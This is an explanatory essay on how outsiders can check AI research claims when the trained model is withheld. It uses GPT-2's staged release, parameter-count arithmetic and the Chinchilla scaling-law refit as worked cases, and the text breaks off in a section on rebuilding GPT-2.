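# Verifying AI results when the trained model is withheld

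## What OpenAI released and withheld with GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, an artificial intelligence laboratory in San Francisco, announced a language model named GPT-2 in a blog post, *Better language models and their implications*. A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every word that might come next in a text. It can write whole paragraphs by repeatedly picking a likely word and adding it to the text. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion adjustable numbers, more than ten times as many as its predecessor GPT, and OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI said in the post that it would not release the trained model because it feared misuse. It published a technical paper, a program for generating text and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the training text, the training program and the larger models.

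Machine learning researchers normally check each other's results by downloading the model and running it. Shevlane observes in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work, that the best description of a model is the model itself. OpenAI withheld the GPT-2 model behind its headline results, so outsiders could not check them this way. Developers have often done the same since, some publishing a model's design and others only its scores. Outsiders who want to verify such results have to test claims about a model that only its developer has.

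Much of the claim for GPT-2 rested on perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. To compute it, a researcher runs the model over a text of N words, records the probability p it gave to each actual next word, and takes exp(−(1/N) × the sum of log p). A perplexity of 17 means the model was, on average, about as unsure as someone choosing among 17 equally likely words, so lower is better. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that accompanied the announcement, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) reported that GPT-2 set records on seven of eight language-modelling datasets without being trained on any of them. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the full GPT-2 scored 17.48, compared with an earlier record of 18.3. The small version that anyone could download scored 37.50.

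### What a trained model is made of

A neural network's architecture is its design before any training: its layers, their sizes and how they connect. GPT-2 is a Transformer, a design Google researchers introduced in 2017. It breaks a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which mixes in information from the tokens that came before. Radford and colleagues reported that the full model has 48 layers and a width of 1,600, meaning each token's list holds 1,600 numbers. Its vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, and it can process up to 1,024 at a time.

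The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training sets inside the architecture. Together with the architecture and the code to run it, they are the trained model. The architecture determines how many weights there are. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers and a width of 768. Each Transformer layer holds about 12 × width² weights, so the 12 layers hold 85 million. Another 39 million give every token in the vocabulary its own list of 768 numbers, and a little under a million mark positions in the text. The total is 124 million. Radford and colleagues reported 117 million, a mistake that dominikbell notes in *gpt-2*, a public copy of OpenAI's code repository. Readers could have found this mistake using only the paper, but they could not have calculated the values of the weights, because the architecture does not determine them.

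Training sets the values of the weights. The training code starts by filling the architecture with small random numbers, then feeds in text. Each GPT-2 training step used a batch of 512 passages, or about half a million tokens if every passage ran to the full 1,024. At each position, the model predicts the next token, and the code compares the prediction with the actual next token. The code then calculates which way to move each weight to make the correct token slightly more probable, moves all the weights a little, and takes the next batch. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training, and people usually mean the last checkpoint when they say "the model".

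Hyperparameters are settings that people choose before a training run begins. They include the batch size and the learning rate, which governs how far each step moves the weights. A bad learning rate can ruin a run. Radford and colleagues gave the batch size, but they wrote only that they had tuned the learning rate by hand for each of their four models, without giving the values.

OpenAI published sampling code, which loads trained weights, runs the model forward and picks tokens to produce text. This code cannot train a model because it has no procedure for changing the weights. But it has to build the network in order to run it, so anyone who opened the files could see the exact architecture in working form. OpenAI stated that it was withholding the training code, while Shevlane writes that the repository held some of the code necessary for training. Both are right, since a training program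 needs the same network definition. An outsider who wanted to train the model still had to write the code that reads in the data, scores the predictions and updates the weights.

OpenAI described how it built GPT-2's training dataset, WebText, but did not release the dataset itself. Its staff collected 45 million links posted on the discussion site Reddit, keeping only those that had earned at least three "karma", Reddit's measure of other users' approval. They extracted the text from the linked pages, dropped links created after December 2017, and removed duplicates and all Wikipedia pages, which left slightly over 8 million documents. An outsider could follow the same steps and get a similar dataset, but not the same one, because web pages change and vanish, and because OpenAI described part of the process only as "some heuristic based cleaning", without specifying which documents it removed.

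Shevlane summarizes a trained model as code plus data plus compute. The last of these, compute, would cost 25,000 to 50,000 dollars from a cloud provider for GPT-2, by Shevlane's estimate. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gives a similar estimate, reported in Willison (2026), of about 43,000 dollars for 32 of Google's TPU v3 processors running for 168 hours at 8 dollars an hour each. The running time is the least certain part of that calculation. Hugging Face's *GPT-2*, the model's page on a site where developers share models, lists 256 TPU cores for the largest version (which fits Karpathy's 32 if each was an eight-core unit) but notes that OpenAI never disclosed how long training took.

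The only known way to get weights from an architecture, data and settings is to pay for a training run. Even with all three, a run that started from different random numbers or used the text in a different order would produce different weights, though the model should be about as good. Training a model to GPT-2's level has become much cheaper since 2019. In January 2026 Karpathy could beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests after three hours of training on one machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips, for about $73. But that run used methods improved over seven years, so it is weak evidence of how hard it was to rebuild GPT-2 from its paper in 2019.

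### Reproduction and replication

Reproduction means getting a reported result again with the original authors' code, data or weights, for example by downloading the model, running the test and comparing the numbers. Replication means getting it again with a rebuilt model, which is one that someone has built independently, using the published description. Many writers, including OpenAI, use the two words interchangeably. In February OpenAI conceded that some researchers could "reproduce" its results, and in August it counted more than five groups that had "replicated" GPT-2. Both times it meant people building the model from scratch.

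A failed reproduction means something different from a failed replication. If someone runs the original weights through the original test and gets a worse score, the reported score is in doubt. If a rebuilt model scores worse than the original, the original claim may be false, or the person rebuilding it may have guessed the learning rate wrong, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. In February 2019, anyone could reproduce the results of the smallest GPT-2. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had set the records, outsiders could only attempt a replication or trust OpenAI's report.

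### The reasons OpenAI gave

OpenAI's stated worry was that people would use large language models "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It listed misleading news articles, impersonation of other people online, automated abuse or faked posts on social media, and spam and phishing. Nobody outside OpenAI had the model, so there were no cases of misuse to cite, and the evidence was the quality of the model's writing. The announcement showed fluent samples, which OpenAI admitted it had picked by hand. OpenAI estimated that the model produced reasonable text about half the time on subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, and did worse on technical or obscure ones. This was decent evidence that the model could write well, but rather thin evidence that it was dangerous. OpenAI's staff came close to agreeing later that year in *Release Strategies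 and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, the laboratory's report on the episode, where Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) recalled that at the time of the first post they had been unsure how best to characterize the risk of cheaper disinformation.

OpenAI's other reason was that it wanted GPT-2 to serve as a case study for debate among AI researchers over what to publish when a finding could do harm. It wrote that researchers in biotechnology and cybersecurity had long debated this question and that AI researchers would eventually have to as well. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI had predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its traditional publishing, and it now described the GPT-2 decision as a possible early instance. It called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was not sure the decision was right.

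OpenAI acknowledged in its February post that some researchers had the technical capacity to reproduce the model and publish it. It hoped that withholding the model would initially limit how many organisations could release one like it, and give the field more time to discuss the consequences. It also urged governments to monitor the spread of AI technologies and measure how fast they were improving.

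Withholding the weights to prevent misuse also made the paper's results harder to verify, because a sceptic needs the same weights to rerun a benchmark that a spammer would need to generate text. OpenAI could publish its method, scores and samples without giving others the model's capability, and it did so. It could not release the weights, which would have let outsiders confirm the scores directly, without also releasing that capability.

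### Inside the lab

Shevlane's thesis gives a fuller account of the motives. It draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, including OpenAI staff, held between 2019 and 2021. Many interviewees appear under invented names. The main source on the release is "Cameron", a senior member of OpenAI.

In 2018, before GPT-2, OpenAI staff and others published a long report on the malicious use of AI. In it they considered whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold results for security reasons, but left the question open. One of the report's authors, who worked at OpenAI, told Shevlane that it was easier to talk about publication norms than to do something about them.

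OpenAI staff played with GPT-2 through 2018 as it trained. Cameron remembers describing it as "deep fakes for text" and asking people whether that was anything to worry about. Some replied that OpenAI should not release it before the American midterm elections that November. The model kept improving. Around the turn of the year, Cameron used it to generate fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting, and posted the results to colleagues along with the number of attempts each had taken. Some had come out right the first time, and people at OpenAI grew more alarmed.

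Cameron acknowledges that concern about misuse was only part of the reason for withholding the model. It was also "a symbolic thing", a chance to "take a stance and do something different to the default". "Robin", a colleague on the policy team, also mentioned "some symbolism". They expected progress to speed up, and they thought that if the field did not start changing its habits while the stakes were low enough for the effort to look like a joke, it would not be ready when the stakes were high some years later. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, made a similar case on the record in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). Clark argued that a field hoping to build very powerful systems would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating its own because AI had none.

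In January 2019 a Google team published a blog post about Transformer-XL, an architecture related to GPT-2's, and listed "generating realistic, long articles" as one of its exciting potential applications. Cameron and others at OpenAI read the post and concluded that another company might soon release a similar model in the usual way. Cameron recalls thinking, "We should try and frame this." If the other company released first, withholding GPT-2 would achieve nothing because the capability would already be public, and OpenAI would have lost the chance to set the terms of the debate.

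These are the recollections of people who made the decision and had reason to defend it. Their admission of symbolism is still easy to believe, because it doesn't make the danger sound greater and it agrees with what OpenAI published at the time about wanting a case study. It also helps explain why OpenAI so loudly announced a model it said it was worried about, since it could have published nothing if it had only wanted to slow the spread of the technique.

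### The four stages

In its February announcement, OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It named the policy "staged release" only in May, defining it as publishing successively larger versions of a model over time and studying the effects of each between stages. Other developers have since also used the term for releasing successively less restricted versions. OpenAI released all four model sizes in the paper over nine months. The parameter counts below are corrected, with the paper's original figures in brackets.

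| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Layers | Width | Published at the same time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million (117) | 12 | 768 | Paper, sampling code |
| May | 355 million (345) | 24 | 1,024 | Generated text from all four sizes, part of WebText, a simple detector of generated text |
| 20 August | 774 million (762) | 36 | 1,280 | First version of the report by Solaiman and colleagues, a template agreement for sharing models |
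| 5 November | 1,558 million (1,542) | 48 | 1,600 | Updated report and documentation, a stronger detector |

OpenAI released GPT-2 in large steps. According to MIT Technology Review, the February model was 8 per cent of the size of the full model, the May model about a quarter and the August model half. The February model came with an ordinary open-source licence, to which OpenAI had added a line asking people to use GPT-2 responsibly and to label what they made with it. Shevlane doubts that the line was enforceable and knows of no attempt to enforce it.

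In May OpenAI explained what it had considered before releasing the 355-million-parameter version. It had looked at how easily different kinds of user could get coherent text out of each size, how much human help this took, what people were already doing with the small model and how much demand there was for good uses. It had also considered how soon others would build and publish something similar, which favoured release because withholding a model achieves less when outsiders can rebuild it. OpenAI judged the new model riskier than the smallest one but much less risky than the full one, and it believed that many groups could already train a model as good.

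The May package also contained the first substantial evidence about the full model that outsiders could examine. OpenAI published about 250,000 samples of generated text for each combination of model size and sampling setting, including the 1.5-billion-parameter model, for research on detection, bias and misuse. Outsiders could not use the samples to confirm a perplexity score, which requires the probabilities that a model assigns to a given text, but the samples were far better evidence than a page of hand-picked stories. At the same time, OpenAI began sharing the two largest versions privately with selected research partners.

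When OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 in August, it described coordination between laboratories as difficult but possible. It could point to Hugging Face, which was then building conversational software, and to the makers of Grover, a similar model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, who had both held back their larger models. It could also report that nobody had yet publicly released a model of GPT-2's full size. OpenAI planned to release its own within a few months unless partners' findings or misuse of the 774-million version gave it reason to stop. Two days later, a pair of computer science graduates from Brown University put a rebuilt version of the 1.5-billion-parameter model online for anyone to download. In September, the software company Salesforce released CTRL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model.

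Shevlane estimates that a malicious actor could first have downloaded a model similar to the full GPT-2 about four to seven months after the first announcement. OpenAI had asked only for a delay, so this estimate is a fair measure of the delay it achieved.

### Why OpenAI released the full model

For those nine months, OpenAI's policy staff watched for misuse. Solaiman and colleagues sorted potential abusers into three tiers by skill: curious or ideologically driven amateurs, programmers able to build something like a spam tool, and well-resourced groups such as state-run ones. They monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate campaigns, and they consulted security experts. On the forums they found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, most of whom showed little understanding of the technology. They attributed the discussion to press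 coverage of the February announcement, and it had declined by mid-May. Later they saw some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing, but no accompanying code or documentation.

"We've seen no strong evidence of misuse so far," OpenAI wrote on 5 November. Forum monitoring can detect amateurs and some programmers, but Solaiman and colleagues conceded that it would probably miss a government or a sophisticated criminal group, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. During the monitoring period, OpenAI had also released no model larger than half the full size. The absence of abuse could mean that the feared uses were unattractive, or that the available models were not yet good enough for them. OpenAI thought that misuse would become more likely as such systems grew more reliable and coherent.

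OpenAI decided to release the full model partly because people had found good uses for the smaller versions, such as completing code and correcting grammar. The improvement over the August model, which had 774 million parameters, also looked small. In a survey by partners at Cornell University, readers rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.07 for the 355-million version. OpenAI wrote that this small gain made it more inclined to publish.

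Solaiman and colleagues wrote that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy, because motivated people could rebuild GPT-2 whether or not OpenAI released it. Cameron confirmed to Shevlane that the number of similar models in circulation had contributed to the decision. Publicly, OpenAI said that larger language models had come out since August, and that it was continuing with its original plan so that the field would have a test case of a complete staged release. The two accounts are compatible, though the public one makes the final step sound more like the end of a schedule than Cameron's does.

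The November release changed GPT-2 from a withheld model, whose results are public but whose weights are not, into an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. GPT-2 is still heavily used, and Hugging Face's page for the smallest version showed about 10 million downloads a month in 2026. Since 5 November 2019, anyone has been able to run the full model on WikiText-103 and check whether its perplexity is 17.48. Reproducing the training is harder because OpenAI never released WebText in full, and Hugging Face still lists the exact details of the training run as undisclosed.

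## Working out what the published material alone can test

An outsider can start checking a withheld model by listing the developer's claims and comparing each one with what the developer published. One sentence can contain several claims. In the abstract of the GPT-2 paper, Radford and colleagues reported that the model reached 55 F1 on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about short passages, and so matched or beat three of four earlier systems without using CoQA's 127,000-plus training examples. (F1 measures how far the words of an answer overlap with those of a reference answer.) Checking the score of 55 requires running the model, but a reader can check the comparison by looking up the four earlier systems' published scores. The claim about training examples is harder to check than it seems, because web text can contain the test passages even if nobody put them there on purpose.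 Radford and colleagues looked for such overlap and found about 15 per cent of CoQA's news documents in WebText, the model's training data, but nobody outside OpenAI could repeat that search.

The table lists six common kinds of claim against five kinds of material. Every column after the first applies to an outsider who also has the published description.

| Claim | Description only | Training code | Data | API | Weights |
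|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size and compute | Size by arithmetic; compute if the developer gives the token count | Confirms the size | Gives the tokens in one pass | Very little | Exact size, not compute |
| Benchmark scores | Only whether the numbers agree with each other | Only through a rebuilt model | Whether the test material was in the training text | Often, if it returns what the scoring needs | Yes |
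| Cause of an improvement | Only if the developer ran a controlled comparison | Yes, by retraining with one change at a time | Needed for that retraining | No | Rarely |
| Inner mechanisms | No | Only in a rebuilt model | No | No | Yes |
| Memorised training text | No | Only in a rebuilt model | Confirms that a passage was there to memorise | Partly | Finds candidates, which the data can confirm |
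| Risk | The developer's reasoning | What a copy would cost | What harmful material went in | Behaviour behind the developer's filters | Behaviour without filters and after retraining |

Size and compute are in the same row of the table but need different evidence. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so anyone who knows a model's size and how many tokens it trained on can estimate the compute. Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind described in 2022 but did not release, has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by 70 billion by 1.4 trillion gives about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. The same estimate is impossible for GPT-2 because OpenAI did not disclose how many times the model went through WebText. The weights don't help, since a weights file is the same size after a day of training as after a month.

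Weights also do little to show why one model is better than another. Suppose a developer changes both the architecture and the training data, and the new model scores higher. Someone with both sets of weights can confirm the gain, but to find its cause they have to train again with only one of the changes, which requires the training code and data. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (Corley, Lehmann and colleagues, 2026) found this problem throughout research on models trained on satellite images. It audited 152 papers from 2019 to 2025. Of the 126 that named their training data, 94 used a combination that no other paper in the audit had used, so readers often could not tell whether a better design or better data had produced an improvement.

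One harmful output is enough to prove that a model can produce one, but harmless outputs can't rule out the possibility, however many there are. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) made this point about defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker designs to make a system err. They called robustness a negative goal because a developer has to show that no attack works. Outsiders with the weights can try the widest range of attacks, including retraining the model for a harmful purpose, but even they can't prove that no danger exists. Outsiders with only a description, like the readers of OpenAI's February 2019 post, can judge little beyond the developer's argument.

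### Counting GPT-2's parameters by hand

The model's size is the easiest claim to test from a description. The rule of about 12 × width² weights per layer is enough to reveal OpenAI's mistake about the smallest GPT-2. With an exact formula, a reader can also check the full model and work out the likely cause of the mistake. If V is the vocabulary size, C the number of tokens the model can process at once, d the width and L the number of layers, the weights are as follows:

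- The vocabulary table gives each of V tokens a list of d numbers, which makes Vd.
- The position table gives each of C positions a list of d numbers, which makes Cd.
- Each layer has an attention step, which mixes in information from earlier tokens. It uses four square grids of d × d weights, each with d added constants, which makes 4d² + 4d.
- Each layer also has a feed-forward step, which widens every token's list to 4d numbers and then narrows it again. Widening takes 4d² + 4d weights and narrowing takes 4d² + d, which makes 8d² + 5d.
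- Each layer rescales its numbers twice to keep them in a steady range, at 2d weights a time, which makes 4d. The model does this once more after the last layer, for another 2d.

Adding these up gives:

Parameters = Vd + Cd + L(12d² + 13d) + 2d

For every GPT-2 model, V is 50,257 and C is 1,024. The smallest has d = 768 and L = 12, so the sum is 38,597,376 + 786,432 + 85,054,464 + 1,536 = 124,439,808. Thomas's online calculator in *GPT-2 Parameter Counter* gives the same total. For the full model, with d = 1,600 and L = 48, the sum is 80,411,200 + 1,638,400 + 1,475,558,400 + 3,200 = 1,557,611,200. Radford and colleagues had reported 117 million parameters for the smallest model and 1,542 million for the full model.

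OpenAI corrected the sizes in its code repository before it released the full model, and explained in a note there only that the first counts were wrong "due to an error". Someone at OpenAI probably counted with the first GPT's vocabulary. In all four sizes, the printed figure is too low by between 9,400 and 9,800 times the width. A shortfall that grows in step with width, whatever the number of layers, suggests an error in one of the two tables. The position table has only 1,024 rows, so about 9,700 rows are missing from the vocabulary table. The first GPT had a vocabulary of 40,478 tokens, 9,779 fewer than GPT-2's, and using 40,478 in the formula gives 117, 345, 762 and 1,542 million, exactly as printed.

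A reader who had only the paper could miss that GPT-2 uses the same vocabulary table twice, once at the start to turn tokens into numbers and again at the end to score every possible next token. Thomas (2026), a programmer who builds GPT-2-style models from scratch, used two separate tables, and the small model came to 163 million parameters. The sampling code shows that GPT-2 shares the table, because it creates only one and uses it for both steps.

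The same arithmetic works on larger withheld models. *How does GPT-3 spend its 175B parameters?* explains that nearly all the weights in a large Transformer are in the 12Ld² term, so the size grows with the number of layers and the square of the width. GPT-3, the 2020 successor whose weights OpenAI withheld, has 96 layers and a width of 12,288. Its layers hold about 174 billion weights and its vocabulary table another 0.6 billion, consistent with the advertised 175 billion. The count is weak evidence about anything else, since a developer can describe a network of the right size and still misreport its scores, and OpenAI's miscount of GPT-2's weights had no effect on that model's perplexity.

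### Refitting Chinchilla's scaling law from a figure

The Chinchilla paper is a better test of how much an outsider can check from published material, because its claim was a scientific result that other developers were using to plan expensive training runs. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) asked how to divide a fixed training budget between model size and training text. They trained more than 400 models and concluded that a developer who doubles the size of a model should also double the number of training tokens. By this rule a model should train on about 20 tokens per parameter, as Chinchilla did.

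They reached the conclusion in three ways. In the third, they fitted a formula, or scaling law, to the results of their training runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how poorly the trained model predicts each next token on average (it is the logarithm of the model's perplexity). N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. The other two terms are the loss added by limited model size and limited text, and α and β govern how fast those terms shrink. Since compute is about 6ND, the best model size for a given budget grows as compute to the power a, where a = β/(α + β). If a is 0.5, model size and text should grow in equal proportion.

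DeepMind published neither the models nor a list of their losses. But Hoffmann and colleagues did include a scatter plot with a dot for each run, placed by model size and compute and coloured by loss. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, recovered the numbers from this plot. They converted the figure to a format that stores a drawing as a list of shapes, then read off each dot's exact position and colour. They used the axis labels to convert positions into sizes and compute, and the colour scale to convert colours into losses. The scale had only 256 shades, so they could recover a loss only to within about 0.01. One axis had no tick marks, so they also had to guess exactly where its labels pointed.

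This gave them 245 runs. They excluded five that had very little text for their size and unusually high losses, and fitted the formula to the other 240 by the original procedure. To measure the uncertainty, they used bootstrapping, drawing 4,000 random samples of 240 runs from their data, with repeats allowed, and refitting the formula to each.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues | Standard error of the refit |
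|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 | 1,293.23 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |
| a | 0.454 | 0.5126 | 0.02 |

The original values of E, α and β in this table are more precise than the ones in the published text. Besiroglu and colleagues found them in comments that Hoffmann and colleagues had left in their paper's source file. The published text rounds β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which changes the data term by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens. Rounding explained most of the poor fit between the printed formula and the dots, though the refit still did significantly better than the formula with unrounded values.

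An attentive reader could have doubted the original paper's confidence interval for a without recovering any of the plotted data. The interval ran from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues found a standard error of 0.018, which gives an 80 per cent interval about 0.05 wide, 50 times wider than the published one. An interval narrows with the square root of the number of observations, so making theirs 50 times narrower would take 50², or 2,500, times their 240 observations. That is 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. The published interval also excluded 0.5, which is roughly what Hoffmann and colleagues had got from their other two methods.

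Borgeaud, one of the lead authors at DeepMind, confirmed the fault after the first version of the re-analysis came out. The team's program had averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them. This put the quantity it was minimising on the wrong scale, so the program stopped before it reached the best fit. The same thing happened every time the team refitted the formula to estimate its uncertainty. The fitted values hardly moved from their starting points, so they came out nearly alike and the interval looked extremely narrow.

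Chinchilla's main result still held. The faulty fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which conflicted with the model DeepMind had trained, while the corrected fit implies about 20 and agrees with the other two methods. The error most affected people who had used the formula itself. Besiroglu and colleagues listed studies that had used it to weigh training costs against the cost of serving users, to estimate carbon footprints and to choose the size of a small open model, as well as several of Epoch's own studies.

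Epoch had published its data and code, so others could check its work in turn. Shape of Code's *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a blog post, describes a second extraction directly from the paper's PDF, which gave model sizes about 10 per cent different from Epoch's. After an exchange with Besiroglu and Erdil, the blogger traced the gap to a reference line near the 40 billion mark, which was actually at about 39.6 billion. Refitting with the blogger's sizes raised A from 514 to 548.5 but left E, α and β the same to two decimal places, so Epoch's correction does not depend on a precise reading of the axis.

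*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) applied the parameter arithmetic to the same paper. Hoffmann and colleagues had listed the dimensions and sizes of 50 models. Every printed size differed from the result of the standard formula, by 7.4 per cent on average and 15.2 per cent at most. For the smallest model, the formula gives 42 million parameters, while the paper lists 44 million. Schaeffer and colleagues could match 44 of the 50 sizes by assuming five attention grids in each layer instead of four. When they refitted the scaling law with each set of sizes, the coefficients barely changed, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter.

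Adding a constant to every model's size, or subtracting one, would have changed the result more. When Schaeffer and colleagues did this deliberately, α ranged from 0.199 to 0.481. Researchers introduce a similar error when they disagree about whether to count the vocabulary table, which makes up 31 per cent of the smallest GPT-2 and only 5 per cent of the largest. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, compared with Chinchilla's 0.50. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributed much of the gap to Kaplan's team leaving out the vocabulary table while working with small models. Comparing two scaling laws therefore requires knowing what each team counted.

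All of this work took DeepMind's plotted data points as given. Besiroglu and colleagues could show that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted the wrong curve to their data. If DeepMind had misrecorded the losses, the refit would have used the wrong values, and nobody outside DeepMind could have found the error without training their own models.

### What outsiders learned only from GPT-2's weights

Researchers made several discoveries about GPT-2 that they could not have made just by reading about it. In 2020 a team from Google, OpenAI and several universities generated hundreds of thousands of passages with the full model and selected those it gave suspiciously high probabilities. They recovered hundreds of stretches of training text word for word, some containing people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. Their method needed only the model's output and probabilities, so an API that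 provided both at that scale would have been enough. But confirming that a passage was in the training text requires access to that text, and OpenAI helped them check against WebText, which was unreleased.

Studying a model's inner mechanisms requires its weights. In 2022 researchers at Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory, worked out how the smallest GPT-2 completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". While the model ran, they overwrote the output of individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention step, and checked whether it still rated "Mary" as more likely than "John". They traced most of the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 heads. Researchers could not do this through an API that only accepts and returns text. But OpenAI had released this smallest model from the start, so withholding the larger ones did not prevent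 the study.

Comparing a rebuilt model with published scores alone can miss differences that appear only when the original weights are available. Thomas (2026), in *How I use AI on this blog*, trained several models of GPT-2's smallest size and compared them with OpenAI's original on their loss on unseen text and on how well they followed instructions after further training on examples. OpenAI's weights consistently scored higher on the instruction test, even against rebuilt models with a lower loss. Running that test on the original meant training it further, which requires the weights. Thomas (2026), in *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, reran the comparison after fixing a bug, and suspected that some of the changes in the results came from a training setting that was hard to match between two software frameworks. The gap is unexplained and was found in these particular models,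 so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

### Weights without the training system

In *Numbat*, Tran and Dang (2026) reversed OpenAI's arrangement by releasing the weights and keeping the training system private. Numbat is a machine learning framework, software for building and training models, which they wrote from scratch at CloudKites, an Australian company. To show that it worked, they trained a 25.9-million-parameter model to find and label objects in photographs, starting from random weights and making 500 passes through 118,287 images. The model scored 0.4956 on mean average precision, a measure from 0 to 1 that is higher when a model finds the right objects and draws boxes tightly around them. The published score for the same class of model, trained with the standard software, is 0.502.

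The weights, the scores after each pass and a full list of hyperparameters were published in September 2026, but Numbat's source code was not. An outsider can load the weights into the standard software, run the standard test and check whether the score is 0.4956.

Outsiders can verify the accuracy scores without access to Numbat, but Tran and Dang go too far when they write that this holds for every reported number. They also report that a training step took 185.9 milliseconds in Numbat, against 192.8 in the standard software, and outsiders can't check the Numbat time without the program. Their central claim is that an independently written system can match the standard one's training. The weights are consistent with that claim, but they don't show which program produced them. An outsider could follow the published settings in the standard software, but that would test the settings rather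 than Numbat.

Corley and colleagues audited 152 papers on models for satellite images and found that 39 per cent came without weights, though the share was lower at major venues. About half of the papers without weights, 19 per cent of the total, had public code, so an outsider would have to try repeating the training to check their results. The audit used language models to extract the facts from each paper. Human annotators checked a sample of 37 papers and agreed with 89 per cent of the entries, which is good enough for a rough proportion.

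To check a score, an outsider needs the exact test procedure as well as the released weights. In the same audit, Corley and colleagues found 252 cases in which two or more papers reported a score for the same model, on the same benchmark, by what looked like the same method. Half of these agreed to within 0.1 points, but 47 differed by at least 5. Two papers reported scores of 30.1 and 62.2 for a model called CROMA on mapping cashew plantations, but did not describe their test set-ups in enough detail for a reader to explain the difference.

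### Choosing between rebuilding, limited access and proof

The arithmetic should come first, because it takes little effort and can expose a mistake before anyone pays for a training run. The method for checking whatever remains depends on what the claim is about.

An outsider should test a claim about a method by training new models. The Chinchilla claim that model size and the amount of training text should grow equally is meant to hold for anyone who trains a language model, so Chinchilla's own weights have little bearing on it. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, Google's PaLM 2 team got the same result with their own models, and researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek also found roughly equal growth, though the best ratio of tokens to parameters depended on the quality of the data. Testing a claim about what caused an improvement also requires retraining the model.

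If the claim is about what one particular model does, the outsider should ask for limited access to it, through an API or another supervised arrangement, because a rebuilt model may have memorised different passages or fail in different places. Where either method would work, it is usually better to try access first. Carlini and colleagues recalled that the researchers in one review of published defences had spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as testing them. Rebuilding can also fail without an error message, as when Tran and Dang lost 43 passes through their data to an early run that stalled at about a fifth of the target score.

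Neither a rebuilt model nor ordinary access can show whether a developer is being honest, for instance about whether the model behind the API is the one that produced the published scores. That requires a proof that ties the result to a specific set of weights. Testing a claim about a model's inner mechanisms requires the weights themselves. An outsider who cannot get them can study a similar open-weight model, but should present the findings as being about that model.

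## Rebuilding GPT-2 from its description

Between February and November 2019, an outsider who doubted the full GPT-2's scores could test them only by training another model. Students made two well-documented attempts. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced in June that he had replicated the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but soon learned that his version was far worse than OpenAI's. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, announced a replication that came close to OpenAI's model in performance.

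A replicator first has to write down every setting and mark the guesses, rebuild the data, and test the whole pipeline on a small model. The replicator then has to train at full size, evaluate the result with code that also runs on the original developer's models, and ask the original authors about whatever is still unclear. Full-size training costs far more than all the other steps combined, so it is best to find mistakes before it starts. Neither team followed this order exactly.

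### Writing down the settings

Leahy began with the paper and OpenAI's sampling code, which he described to Shevlane as "basically 80% of what you need". These specified the complete architecture, but to write his own training code he also needed settings that OpenAI had not published. He listed the differences he knew of in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, a technical blog post about the project. The table arranges the main ones as a replicator might before training, and its last column gives the status of each choice.

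| Setting | What OpenAI had published | What Leahy did | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Paper and working code | The same | Known |
| Dropout | No details | Chose his own | Guess |
| Learning-rate schedule | No values | Chose his own | Guess |
| Optimizer | Not stated; Leahy assumed Adam | Used Adafactor | Forced by lack of memory |
| Extracting text from web pages | Two programs, Dragnet and Newspaper | Used Newspaper only | Deliberate change |
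| Joining documents | No explanation | Put an end-of-text marker between them | Guess |
| Choosing passages | No explanation | Favoured long texts | Deliberate change |

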